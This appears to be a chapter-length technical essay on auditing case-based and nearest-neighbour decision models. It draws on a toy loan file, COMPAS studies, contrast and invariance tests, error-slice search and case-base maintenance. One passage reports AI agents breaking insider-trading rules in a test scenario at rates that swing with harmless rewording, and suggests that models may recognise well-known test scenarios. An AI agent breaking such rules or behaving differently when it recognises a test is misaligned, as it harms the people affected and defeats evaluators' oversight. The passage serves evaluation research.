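| How the auditors ordered the dimensions | Raw scores | Deciles | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 84% | 100% | 72% |
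| By linear regression | 82% | 22% | 0% |
| By correlation | 84% | 100% | 72% |

The perfect score in the first row was suspicious. Converting raw numbers to deciles discards information but should preserve their order, so any conflict between raw scores should still appear after the conversion. The auditors found one man with a raw reoffending score of 0.14 in the seventh decile, and another with a lower raw score, 0.11, in the eighth. They then ran the check on the conversion, treating the raw score as the situation and the decile as the verdict. The conversion was 100% consistent for violent reoffending, 47% for failing to appear and 23% for reoffending in general. They concluded that the conversion in this much-used dataset was faulty, which earlier studies seemed to have missed.

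The check had found a real anomaly, but van Woerkom (2025) investigated further in a doctoral thesis also called *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* and revised that diagnosis. COMPAS had probably ranked defendants against several different reference populations, so the same raw score could correctly lead to different deciles. To reconstruct these populations, van Woerkom linked each pair of defendants whose score-to-decile conversions contradicted each other, then used an algorithm to sort defendants into groups with no linked pairs. This produced three groups each for reoffending and for failing to appear. Some groups were over 99.5% male although the algorithm had no information about sex, so COMPAS probably used separate populations for men and women. Studies that compare deciles across these groups are therefore comparing values on different scales.

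### What consistency can rule out

Van Woerkom also proved two general results. The first confirms that grouping input values into ordered bands, as deciles should do, never raises consistency. Any comparison that holds between two raw values also holds between their bands, so every existing conflict remains and new ones can appear.

The second result concerns *generalized linear models*, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. They predict

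$$\hat y=m\Big(\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i x_i\Big)$$

where each feature $x_i$ has a fixed weight $\beta_i$ and the function $m$ only ever moves in one direction. Suppose that $m$ rises, and order each feature by the sign of its weight. If one person is at least as strong as another on every feature, every term in that person's sum is at least as large, so the prediction is too. Decisions from such a model are therefore always 100% consistent.

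An outsider can use this consistency check to test a company's claim that its secret model is a simple regression. If the outsider has all the inputs and the right orders, a single conflict would refute the claim. The developers of COMPAS have described its risk scales as regression models, yet van Woerkom found that the raw risk scores were 0% consistent, even with a fuller version of the data. Other researchers have argued that COMPAS depends on age in a more complicated way than a linear formula allows. Van Woerkom thinks missing inputs are the likelier cause, and the check can't settle the dispute until somebody obtains them.

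### Arguing from precedent

The result model has nothing to offer when no precedent forces a verdict. Prakken and Ratsma extended it with *a fortiori case-based argumentation*, or AF-CBA, which builds an argument for a model's verdict from past cases even when they differ from the new one. The program plays both sides of a debate:

1. The proponent cites a precedent with the same verdict and as few relevant differences as possible.
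2. The opponent points out features on which the new case is weaker than the precedent, or cites a case with the opposite verdict.
3. The proponent replies that the new case's strengths on other features compensate for its weaknesses. Against an opposing case, the proponent argues that such compensation turns the original precedent into one with no relevant differences.

If the proponent can answer every objection, the program presents the debate as a "justification". Peters and colleagues chose that word because the method uses no information about the model's internal workings. Dodge's objection to explaining black boxes with similar cases therefore also applies if a user mistakes the debate for the model's own reasoning.

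Suppose the bank has corrected G and wants to justify refusing P. The best precedent is F, who has the same income. The opponent replies that F's debt is 8 and P's is only 5. P is no worse than F on any feature, so nothing compensates for the difference, and the bank's argument should fail. But the original method lets the bank reply with an empty compensation, which amounts to saying that the difference doesn't matter. This guarantees that the program can justify any verdict, including the refusal of P, so an auditor should give little weight to the fact that a justification exists.

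In *An Exploration into A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation as an Interpretable Classification Approach* (2026), Peters, Bex and Prakken test AF-CBA as a classifier in its own right and remove the empty move. The program tries to justify each verdict in turn, and falls back on the more common verdict if it can justify both or neither. It can justify neither for P, and approvals outnumber refusals by four to three, so P would get the loan.

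The test used data on university admissions, telephone customers who switched provider, terrorist incidents, and reoffending from the COMPAS dataset. The figures below are for the more elaborate of two versions. This version learns from the data which features can compensate for others.

| Dataset | Accuracy of AF-CBA | Accuracy of a decision tree | Cases where AF-CBA justified only one verdict |
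|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 92% | 89% | 86% |
| Customers | 77% | 73% | 71% |
| Terrorist incidents | 95% | 98% | 76% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 64% | 14% |

These accuracies overstate how well the method works because the fallback does well when one verdict is much more common. About 95% of the terrorist incidents had the same label, so a program that always chose it would match AF-CBA's accuracy. On a measure that gives no credit for always choosing the most common label, AF-CBA scored 0.38 and the decision tree scored 0.80.

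On the reoffending data, AF-CBA could justify both verdicts for 86% of people. Someone who saw only the argument for the model's verdict would not know that an equally successful argument existed for the opposite one. When AF-CBA could justify only one verdict, its accuracy was 75%, compared with 66% for the decision tree and 71% for a random forest on the same people. An auditor could ask for arguments on both sides and send the case to a person if both succeed.

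The arguments were usually short, with an average depth of less than three moves. But on the reoffending data they averaged about 72 branches and had as many as 1,093. Peters and colleagues say a study with real users is still needed to establish when people can follow the arguments.

### The standards hidden in the orders

The main objection to all these methods is that they contain general principles. Anyone who orders the debt dimension asserts that debt counts against approval, which is a contributory standard. The result model needs a strong version of this standard, in which debt counts against approval whatever the other features are.

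The assumption that an additional reason for a decision can only strengthen the case for it can fail. Van Woerkom and colleagues borrow an example from Prakken and Sartor, in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but together they may be a reason to go. Suppose a jogger stayed at home on a hot, dry day. A hot, rainy day adds a reason against jogging, so the result model requires the jogger to stay at home again, even though the rain would make the heat bearable.

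An artificial dataset about a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital shows how much this can lower consistency. The hospital must be less than 50 units away if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least 50 units away if the spouse is an out-patient. Distance therefore counts for the benefit in one situation and against it in the other, so no single order is right. In a simplified version with four features, a rule had labelled every case correctly, but only about two-thirds of the cases were consistent, and none of those involving eligible pensioners were. When van Woerkom and colleagues removed the features without a fixed direction from the full dataset and relabelled the cases to match, consistency rose to 100%. A low score can thus result from the auditor's choice of orders even when the decisions are sound.

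The bank could handle an interaction like this by replacing the two features with one, such as "the hospital is at the required distance", but this would write part of the rule into the data.

Learning the orders from data doesn't avoid the objection either. The auditor then takes the standards from the decisions being audited, including their errors, and the method of learning can matter more than the decisions. In the COMPAS audit, switching from manual orders to linear regression lowered the consistency of the supervision levels from 100% to 22% for deciles, and from 72% to 0% for labels. An automatic method will also order features that nobody should treat as reasons. When van Woerkom and colleagues applied correlation to the race field in the COMPAS data, it ranked racial groups by their tendency to reoffend, and the ranking partly reflected each group's size in the data.

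The objection is right that the check relies on principles, but those principles are modest. "Debt counts against approval" doesn't specify how much debt matters, whether income can make up for it, or where the bank should set the cutoff. The nearest-neighbour model requires a more specific assumption, because its distance formula sets an exact rate of exchange between income and debt. Two loan officers who disagree about P could still agree on the orders, and so agree that the file on G conflicts with those on B and C.

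An auditor who doubts an order can also leave it out and treat different values of that feature as incomparable. Each omission makes the check safer but reduces the number of conflicts it can find. Without an order on debt, B no longer conflicts with G, because their debts differ, but C still conflicts with G. Without any orders, the only remaining conflicts are between cases with identical features and different verdicts, such as D and M.

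## Which test cases reveal errors?

Comparing past decisions reveals errors only where some of them conflict. An auditor who can run the model can also test it on new situations, and the choice of situations largely determines which errors appear.

The usual test set is a random sample of past cases kept out of the case base. This is an easy test for a model that decides by resemblance, because most of the sample lies close to the stored cases. Suppose 95 of 100 held-out applicants look like A or D, and five look like P. A model that wrongly refuses all five and gets everyone else right scores 95%.

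### Accuracy by distance

To stop the easy cases from hiding the hard ones, an auditor can report accuracy separately for each range of distances. The distance from a test case $x$ to the nearest stored case is

$$r(x)=\min_i d(x,x_i)$$

The auditor computes $r(x)$ for every test case, sorts the cases into bands, and reports the share of right verdicts in each band.

*Rethinking the generalization of drug target affinity prediction algorithms* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that predict how strongly a molecule blocks a protein. In one dataset, which was split at random, 88% of the test molecules had a similarity above ⅔ to some training molecule. Only 16 of the 873 had no training molecule with a similarity above ⅓. The best model's average error was 0.60 overall but 1.30 on those 16, on a scale where an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of ten.

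Sixteen molecules are too few for a reliable estimate, so Zhang and colleagues also built test sets with about equal numbers in each band. For a second protein, this raised the same model's average error from 0.48 to 0.73. The error within the most similar band hardly changed (0.46 and 0.48), so most of the increase came from testing more unfamiliar molecules.

The choice of bands can also mislead. Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021), in *Memorization vs. Generalization*, measured similarity between texts by their shared words. A classifier of film reviews was correct on 85.0% of reviews in the least similar band and 96.8% in the most similar, but the least similar band held only 1.1% of the reviews. With four groups of equal size, accuracy stayed between 92.8% and 94.1%. On another task, recognising chemical names, the score still rose from 91.3 to 97.3 across equal groups. The similarity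 measure also ignored common words, including "not", so it treated "good movie" and "it's still not a good movie" as identical.

Distance to the nearest stored case flags only one of the bank's three known errors. P is 2.24 away, farther than any stored case is from its own nearest neighbour, but N is only 1 away and M is at distance zero. An error far from the stored cases suggests a gap in the case base, while one close to them suggests a bad label or a missing feature.

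### Near-duplicates

Before measuring accuracy, the auditor should remove test cases that are nearly identical to stored ones. Suppose G applied twice, the clerk entered a refusal both times, and one application went into the test set while the other stayed among the stored cases. The model would copy the stored refusal, and its answer would be scored as correct because it matched the refusal on file.

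Duplicates are common even in well-known datasets. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-duplicates in the training data for 3.3% of the test images in CIFAR-10 and 10% of those in CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) added duplicates in experiments on many datasets. Of six kinds of model, decision trees gained the most from the duplicates at a 10% duplication rate, followed by nearest-neighbour models.

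*Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) shows the effect building up during training. The study measured the correlation (multiplied by 100) between a program's ratings of image captions and human ratings. On test samples that had duplicates in the training data, the correlation rose from 32.3 to 36.6 over three passes through the data. With the duplicates removed from the training data, it stayed near 29. Removing training samples at random instead made little difference.

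Searching a language model's training data for exact copies of test items isn't enough, because the data may also contain essentially the same content in different words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that most test items had at least one such "semantic duplicate" in the training data.

Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, link every pair of cases closer than a chosen threshold and put each connected group entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. With a threshold of 1.5, the seven loans form one group of A, B, C and G and another of D, E and F. If the bank tested on the first group, it would train the model only on refusals. When groups are too large, Lavertu and colleagues divide them into denser clusters and then delete any training case that still has a link to a test case.

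### Contrast cases

A *contrast case* differs from another case in one chosen respect. M is a contrast case for D, since both have an income of 3 and a debt of 7 but only M has a guarantor. To make one, the auditor starts from a case with a settled verdict and makes the smallest edit that should change the verdict. The auditor then asks the panel to judge the result.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines a contrast set as a sample of correctly labelled cases within a small distance of the original case. A model has *contrast consistency* on the set only if it gets every case right. On D and M, the loan model is 50% accurate and has no contrast consistency.

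Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, made contrast cases for *Moral Stories* (2020), a dataset of short narratives written by crowdworkers. Each narrative gives a social norm, a situation, a person's intention, and a moral and an immoral action with their consequences. Fitzgerald fine-tuned a language model to classify actions as moral or immoral, then tested it on narratives edited in several ways.

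| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original test set) | – | 2,000 | 99.55% |
| Facts of the story, all types | Yes | 188 | 51.58% |
| Facts: the setting | Yes | 35 | 71.43% |
| Facts: somebody's behaviour | Yes | 107 | 51.40% |
| Facts: an object | Yes | 23 | 26.09% |
| Wording that implies a verdict | No | 328 | 71.65% |
| The social norm | No | 333 | 98.20% |
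| Genders or names | No | 324 | 100% |

Some edits to the facts were only three to five words long. In one story, a child gives classmates cigarettes, which the edit changes to candy cigarettes. The classifier often missed such changes.

These edits reversed the right verdict, so a classifier that judged the originals correctly and ignored the edits would score close to zero. An accuracy of 51% therefore apparently means that this classifier changed its verdict about half the time when it should have, not that it was guessing. When the edit changed an object, it apparently changed its verdict only about a quarter of the time.

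Fitzgerald wrote the edits, and some of the new verdicts are debatable. For instance, one original verdict was that George was wrong to call an ambulance for a minor cut from a nail. Fitzgerald made the nail rusty and reversed the verdict, though some people would still tell George to see a doctor in the morning. Other edits were much larger, such as one that added a newborn baby who dies.

Newer language models do better on tests of this kind. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on 200 small edits to ethical scenarios, using ten styles of prompt. Half of the edits should change the verdict. With the prompts that held up best, accuracy usually fell by two to five percentage points. A model that ignored every edit would have lost nearly half its accuracy, so these models must have responded correctly to most of the edits that should change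 the verdict.

### Invariance tests

An *invariance test* changes something that shouldn't matter and checks that the verdict stays the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) points out that this needs no reference verdicts, because the test compares the model's outputs only with each other. Suppose the bank has corrected G but still includes the branch number in its distance formula. The model refuses N at branch 40 and approves an otherwise identical applicant at branch 10. The auditor can report an error without asking the panel about N.

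If the cases are texts, the auditor can ask a language model to write the variations. The instructions in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tell it to keep the existing wording unchanged and add details about a morally irrelevant feature.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four language models on 2,939 personal dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%.

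Language models can also give different answers to the same text, so some verdicts would have changed without any edit. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original dilemma three times and found that the three verdicts weren't all the same for 8.3% of dilemmas. They conclude that the effect of trivial edits was largely within this "noise floor". But that noise floor is too high for this comparison. They counted an edit as changing the verdict if a single new answer differed from the majority of the three originals, and random variation causes that less often than it causes any disagreement among three answers. The trivial edits therefore probably had some effect. For GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, they changed 7.3% of verdicts, compared with a noise floor of 3.9%.

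The result for point of view is harder to interpret because people often describe their own quarrels in a flattering way, so a judge might reasonably trust a first-person account less than a neutral one. Changing the instructions is a cleaner test because it adds nothing to the story. Asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) found a larger effect when it put AI agents in a published scenario about insider trading and reworded it in ways that made no moral difference. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules at rates that varied by 70.7 percentage points across the versions. Other models refused to trade in every version. They may refuse insider trading consistently, or they may have learned to recognise this well-known scenario. An auditor would need an unpublished scenario to find out.

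A model can also improve on one invariance test while getting worse on another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a language model on moral arguments that it scored itself. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas, compared with 6.6% afterwards. But the rate at which it accepted the user's framing of a situation rose from 5.2% to 7.5%.

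As with the consistency check, a bank that refuses everybody would pass every invariance test. Fitzgerald's classifier was perfect when names and genders changed, but it missed about half the changes that mattered. An auditor therefore needs to test both changes that should affect the decision and changes that shouldn't. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) combines the two in a set of justice scenarios. Each scenario has two reasonable and two unreasonable versions, and the researchers add emotional content to see whether the model still rates the reasonable versions higher.

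### Directional tests

A *directional test* makes a change that should push the verdict a particular way, or at least not the opposite way. For example, reducing an applicant's debt should never turn an approval into a refusal. The auditor takes B, whom the bank approved with an income of 7 and a debt of 3, and lowers the debt to 2. The model now copies G and refuses. The test uses the same principle as the a fortiori check on past decisions, but the auditor can apply it to any invented applicant.

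The right direction isn't always obvious. In the forum study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva added sentences that they expected to shift the blame. One narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink tea even though caffeine gave her severe anxiety. They expected adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to help the narrator, but three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. A person might do the same, because the sentence makes the narrator sound defensive. A failed directional test can therefore be evidence against the auditor's expectation as well as against the model.

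### Searching for groups of errors

Contrast, invariance and directional tests all require the auditor to guess which changes might cause trouble. Another approach is to collect the model's errors on a large test set and search for groups of similar cases where they are unusually common. Researchers call such a group an *error slice*. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires its average loss to exceed the overall average by some margin $\epsilon$:

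$$\mathbb E[\ell\mid S=1]>\mathbb E[\ell]+\epsilon$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a case, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict, and $S=1$ means the case belongs to the group. The group should also be coherent, so that a person can tell what its members have in common. The search needs cases that the model hasn't trained on, because a model often makes almost no errors on its training data.

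This can be simple with tabular data. *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data* (2024) gives the example of a bank dataset that records people's jobs. Among cases with the same true label, the auditor compares the error rate for each job with the overall rate.

Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors*, describe a program that searches combinations of features:

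1. Mark each of the model's verdicts as right or wrong.
2. Choose up to three features and train a decision tree on them to predict those marks.
3. Keep the branches that contain enough cases and have a significantly high error rate.
4. Repeat for the other combinations of features.

The search can produce thousands of overlapping groups, so the auditor has to choose which to investigate. In Ackerman and colleagues' illustration, a model makes 50 errors on 1,000 cases. One set of 37 cases contains 13 of the errors, and another set of 99 cases contains 21. The smaller set has a higher error rate (35% against 21%), but the larger one covers more of the errors (42% against 26%). Some groups will have high error rates by chance, so the auditor should check any promising group on fresh cases.

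This search can't describe a group by a feature that nobody recorded. If the model wrongly refuses everyone with a guarantor, the program might report only that errors are common among applicants with low incomes. A loan officer would have to read the applicants' full files to discover the guarantors.

Images and texts don't come with a table of features. Early methods group errors that have similar internal representations in the network, then ask a person or another model to describe each cluster. *HiBug2* (2025) notes that these clusters are often incoherent, so it first tags the images with visual attributes and then searches for combinations of tags. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model may do badly on the cases in a clearly described cluster but perform normally on the full set of cases that fit the description. For example, if a cluster of wrongly refused applicants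 seems to consist of self-employed people, the auditor should test the model on other self-employed applicants before reporting a problem.

Researchers evaluate search methods by testing whether they recover known error groups in a dataset. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a score called Precision@10, which matches each known group to the most similar discovered group and counts how many of the discovered group's ten most typical members belong to the known group. A method can get a perfect score from ten good examples even if the rest of the group is a mixture, so *CB-SLICE* also measures the share of known members in the whole discovered group. However, good scores may not predict how well a method works in an audit like the bank's. Zhang et al. (2025) observe in *GH-ESD* that existing tests mostly use whole-image classification and simplified misleading correlations.

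### Where reference verdicts come from

Contrast cases and error searches need reference verdicts, and without a rule, somebody has to judge each case individually. The bank could ask several loan officers to read each file separately and record their votes before discussing it. Otherwise, a confident colleague might sway the rest, and the final verdict would hide their initial disagreement.

The proportion of files on which two officers agree can be misleading. If each approves 90% of applicants, they will agree on 82% of files even if they decide at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

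$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the officers agree on 91% of files, kappa is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Agreement also depends on how fine the distinctions are. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked two people to sort models' free-form answers into five categories according to whom each answer blamed. The two agreed on 66.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.57. When the only question was whether the answer blamed the narrator, agreement rose to 88.7% and kappa to 0.76. Similarly, the bank's officers may disagree about the size of a loan but agree that the applicant should get one.

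A high score against a panel's verdicts shows only that the model reproduces them. Fitzgerald reports that Delphi, a model trained to give moral verdicts, matched 98.1% of the labels on one task, 4.3 percentage points more than human annotators did. Delphi may only have learned the habits of the people who wrote the labels. Fitzgerald also cites an objection by Talat and colleagues that moral views develop through debate and dissent, whereas such a model captures the views of one group at one time.

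When the officers remain divided, the bank can leave the case undecided and report the model's verdicts on such cases separately. Counting the majority's view as correct would record an error whenever the model agreed with a reasonable minority. A model's verdicts are also likely to be least stable on undecided cases. In the forum study, edits changed 54.0% of verdicts that nobody was at fault, compared with 8.9% of verdicts that blamed the other person.

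The option to leave a case undecided needs its own check, because a model or panel could use it to avoid difficult judgments. *Consistency Is Not Validity* includes 587 scenarios with a clear consensus. The original model called five of them irresolvable, and 32 when it was given demonstrations of how to answer.

### What each test assumes

None of these tests needs a total standard, but most of them assume something more general than a verdict on a single case.

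| Test | General claim it relies on | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by distance | The distance formula measures relevant similarity | One point of income matters as much as one point of debt |
| Contrast cases | None beyond the verdicts on the two cases | The bank should refuse D and approve M |
| Invariance test | A feature makes no difference in any of the cases tested | The branch number never matters |
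| Directional test | A feature always counts the same way in the cases tested | Less debt never hurts an applicant |
| Search for error groups | None beyond the reference verdicts, though the features or the internal space limit which groups it can find | Errors are common among applicants with low incomes |

An invariance test assumes that a feature never matters, which is a surprisingly strong claim. Moral particularists would object that a feature can be irrelevant in one case and decisive in another. For example, the weather rarely matters in a quarrel between friends, but it does if one of them left the other's dog in a parked car.

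The auditor can meet this objection by asking the panel about each edited pair instead of declaring a feature irrelevant in general. In the forum study, two reviewers read 100 edited dilemmas and judged that all of them preserved the original moral conflict. Such review takes time, however. The study used almost 30,000 more edited dilemmas that the reviewers didn't read, and its results for those depend on the assumption that the same kinds of edit were harmless.

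## What happens when cases are added, removed or relabelled?

The most direct way to fix errors like N, P and M is to change the cases. A *case-level correction* adds, removes, relabels or reweights cases without anyone having to state a rule. The bank can also change the similarity measure, or keep a separate list of corrections that the model checks first.

For a nearest-neighbour model, the auditor can work out the exact effect of each repair. The bank can run the model on all 121 pairs of whole-number scores before and after a change and list the verdicts that differ. The calculations below use $k=1$ and settle ties in favour of approval, as before. Pairs in brackets give income first, then debt.

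### Repairing the three loans

Relabelling G as an approval changes the verdicts for the three applicants with an income of 7 and a debt of 0, 1 or 2, one of whom is N. Deleting G changes the same three verdicts, but only because the next nearest case to all three applicants happens to be an approval. If G had been the only loan in its area, deleting it would have made their verdicts depend on a distant case, whereas relabelling it would have given them a sound precedent. But the bank must know the right verdict to relabel a case, and it can delete one if it only distrusts the recorded verdict.

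Reweighting suits a case that the bank doubts but can't check. With $k=1$ there are no votes to weight, but the bank can double every distance to G. N is then 2 from G and 1.41 from A, so the model approves N. The model still refuses an applicant with G's exact scores, because that applicant's distance to G is zero and doubling doesn't change it.

Suppose the bank corrects G and then adds P as an approval. Seven verdicts change from refusal to approval, P's and six others. A later applicant at (3,5) used to be closest to E, at a distance of 1.41, and is now closest to P, at a distance of 1. The model approves this applicant, although the panel has never considered anyone with those scores. The a fortiori constraint doesn't require the six other approvals, because each of those applicants has less income or more debt than P. Meek suggests collecting more examples wherever a boundary error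 turns up, and these extra changes are a good reason to do so.

Further corrections also have side effects. If the panel would refuse the applicant at (3,5) and the bank adds that refusal to the model's cases, the model starts refusing an applicant at (3,3), whom it had always approved before.

Adding M as an approval is much worse. M and D have the same scores, so every applicant who used to be closest to D now has an approval at the same distance, and ties go to approval. Fifteen verdicts change to approval, including the one for an applicant with no income and a debt of 10. The model still refuses anyone with E's scores, who has more income and less debt than that applicant, so a consistency check would show that this repair is faulty without another opinion from the panel. If ties went to refusal, adding M would change nothing, not even the verdict on M. The repair becomes sensible once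 the bank records guarantors, because applicants without one are then always closer to D than to M.

Changing the weights on income and debt can't help P at all. With weights $w_I$ and $w_D$ on the squared gaps, P's squared distances are:

- $w_I+4w_D$ from D and $9w_I+4w_D$ from B
- $4w_I+w_D$ from E and $4w_I+9w_D$ from C

For any positive weights, D is closer to P than A, B and G are, and E is closer than C, so P's nearest case is always a refusal. Changing the weights is the right fix when the comparison itself is wrong, as with the branch number, but it can affect every applicant at once.

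Keeping corrections in a separate list is the repair that affects the fewest other cases. If the model uses the list only for exact matches, correcting P's verdict changes no other, but the model still refuses people who are almost identical to P. The bank could let each correction apply within a stated distance, and the panel would then decide how widely its verdict applies. Otherwise, that depends on where D, E and F lie.

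| Repair | Verdicts changed, out of 121 | Applicants affected |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel or delete G | 3 | (7,0), (7,1), (7,2) |
| Double the distance to G | 2 | (7,0), (7,1) |
| Add P as an approval, with G corrected | 7 | P and (2,3), (3,4), (3,5), (4,6), (5,6), (6,6) |
| Add M as an approval, with G corrected | 15 | M, P and 13 others, including (0,10) |
| List P's correction for exact matches only, with G corrected | 1 | P |

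### Which cases should a large file keep?

A bank with a million loans can't review each case by hand. Researchers in *case-base maintenance* look for policies for automatically choosing which cases to keep.

*Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data* (Wilson, 1972) describes an early program for deleting cases. The program compares each stored case with the majority verdict of its $K$ nearest neighbours, deletes all the cases that disagree, and then decides new cases by the single nearest neighbour among those that remain. On the seven loans, this comparison flags the same cases as the earlier search for wrong labels. With $K=3$ the program deletes only G, but with $K=1$ it also deletes A, B and C. Only refusals then remain, so the model refuses everybody.

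Wilson proved results about what happens when the number of cases is very large. A small calculation shows why the method works. Suppose that 90% of the applicants with certain scores deserve approval and 10% deserve refusal, for reasons that the file doesn't record. A model that copies one neighbour is wrong whenever the neighbour and the applicant differ, which happens 18% of the time. Three neighbours have a majority for approval with probability

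$$0.9^3+3(0.9^2)(0.1)=0.972$$

So editing keeps 97.2% of the approvals and only 2.8% of the refusals. Approvals now make up 99.7% of the remaining cases, and the error rate falls to about 10.3%, close to the lowest possible rate of 10%. In one of Wilson's examples, the edited rule made about 10% more errors than the best possible rule. He estimated that an observer would need about 100,000 decisions to tell the two rules apart reliably.

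But all the refusals that editing deleted in this calculation were correct. The method improves average accuracy by discarding minority cases, whether or not their labels are wrong. If the bank adds P as an approval and then runs the edit with $K=3$, the program deletes P again.

Another approach asks what a deletion would lose. Smyth and McKenna (2000), in *An Efficient and Effective Procedure for Updating a Competence Model*, define two sets for each case $c$ in a case base $C$:

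$$\text{Coverage}(c)=\{c'\in C: c \text{ solves } c'\}$$
$$\text{Reachability}(c)=\{c'\in C: c' \text{ solves } c\}$$

Coverage is what the case contributes, and reachability is the set of cases that could do its work. Ideally both would refer to all future problems, but nobody can list those, so the stored cases serve as a sample. A case's *relative coverage* gives it less credit for problems that many other cases also solve:

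$$\text{RC}(c)=\sum_{c'\in \text{Coverage}(c)}\frac{1}{|\text{Reachability}(c')|}$$

Suppose one loan "solves", or covers, another if they have the same verdict and are no more than 1.5 apart. With G corrected and P added, B covers A, B, C and G, D covers D, E and F, and P covers only itself. B's relative coverage is 7/6, P's is 1 and A's is 5/6. The *footprint*, a minimal set that covers as much as the whole file, consists of B, D and P (G could replace B).

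Smyth and Keane, in *Remembering To Forget*, used the same two sets to choose which cases to delete. They call a case *pivotal* if no other case can solve it, and *auxiliary* if another case that solves it covers everything it covers. Their footprint policy deletes auxiliary cases first and pivotal ones last. In a test on property valuation, a system started with 50 cases that could solve all 160 test problems, and had to stay below 75 cases as it learned new ones. Random deletion reduced the share of problems it could solve to 86%, and deleting the cases that saved the least computing time reduced it to 80%. The footprint policy kept it at 100%. *Remembering to Add* later proposed building a case base by choosing which cases to add instead of which to delete.

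Wilson's rule therefore removes P first, while Smyth and Keane's removes it among the last. Wilson's rule treats disagreement with the neighbours as a sign of error, whereas the coverage measure takes the stored verdicts as correct. Either assumption can be wrong. For example, before the bank corrects G, no other refusal is within 1.5 of it, so G counts as pivotal and the footprint policy protects it despite the clerical error. Labels therefore need checking before coverage is measured.

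Deleting an auxiliary case can change the decision for a new applicant. E is auxiliary because D covers it, and deleting E leaves the right verdict on every remaining loan. But with P on file, an applicant at (2,5), who was closest to E before the deletion, is now closest to P and gets a loan that the bank would have refused.

### Filing the model's own verdicts

Adding a case can change the model's decisions about other people, even when the case only records what the model already predicted. Suppose that, before P joins the file, the model refuses an applicant at (5,6) and the bank adds the refusal to the file without review. An applicant at (6,5) would have got a loan before this, because the closest case was B. The new refusal is closer than B, so the model now refuses this applicant too.

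*Cautious monotonicity* is a guarantee against this. Write $m(D,x)$ for the verdict that a model with case base $D$ gives on situation $x$. The guarantee is that, for all $x$ and $y$,

$$m\big(D\cup\{(x,m(D,x))\},\,y\big)=m(D,y)$$

Adding a case with the verdict the model already gives it never changes the model's verdict on any other case. The nearest-neighbour model lacks this property, as the applicant at (6,5) shows.

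In *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2021) study the property in a model that treats cases as arguments. The model starts from a default verdict, such as "not guilty". A stored case applies to a new one if the new one has all its features. A more detailed case defeats a less detailed one with the opposite verdict, unless the more detailed case is itself defeated. The default verdict stands if no case defeats it.

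Their example has four precedents. Courts convicted in one case of homicide and one of defamation, and acquitted in one case of homicide in self-defence and one of defamation by a true statement. A new defendant killed in self-defence and also defamed somebody falsely. The model convicts because of the defamation. A second defendant also killed in self-defence, but the defamatory statement was true, and the model acquits. If the court convicts the first defendant before the second comes to trial, however, the new conviction defeats the self-defence acquittal because it is more detailed. The old homicide precedent then applies again, and the model convicts the second defendant, although courts have accepted both self-defence and truth as excuses.

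Paulino-Passos and Toni found the same weakness with 32 American trade-secret cases. When they added a plaintiff's win that the model had already predicted, its prediction in another dispute reversed. A lawyer could exploit this by bringing cases in the right order.

They store only "surprising" cases. The program works from the least detailed cases to the most detailed, and keeps a case only if the model built so far gets it wrong. They prove that the resulting model is cautiously monotonic. When two cases have the same features but contradictory verdicts, the model keeps only the surprising one. For D and M, a bank with refusal as its default would keep M's approval, which removes the contradiction but doesn't find the guarantor.

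A bank could borrow the idea by filing only decisions that a person has reviewed. But the guarantee doesn't extend to corrections, because a correction is by definition a verdict that the model didn't predict. The earlier paper *Cautious Monotonicity in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2020) shows that in a case base without contradictions, if the most detailed cases that apply all agree, the original model returns their verdict. A correction filed with the full description of the case it corrects is the most detailed case that applies there, so in such a case base the model is certain to return the corrected verdict for that case. Neither theorem gives the number of other verdicts that will change.

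### Retraining and fine-tuning a network

We can't calculate exactly how removing G would change an ordinary neural network. The cleanest way to remove G's influence is still to retrain without it, despite the computation required and the random variation between runs. *Fine-tuning* takes less computation because it continues training from the existing weights on a small set of corrected cases.

The choice of corrected cases matters more than their number. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built an artificial search problem in which a model consistently ranked a broad, easily reached region above a better but remote one. They then gave the model true observations and retrained it in 19 runs that all began with this mistake.

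| New observations | Runs corrected by random observations | Runs corrected by observations near the remote region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| 2 | 0 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| 5 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |
| 10 | 0 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

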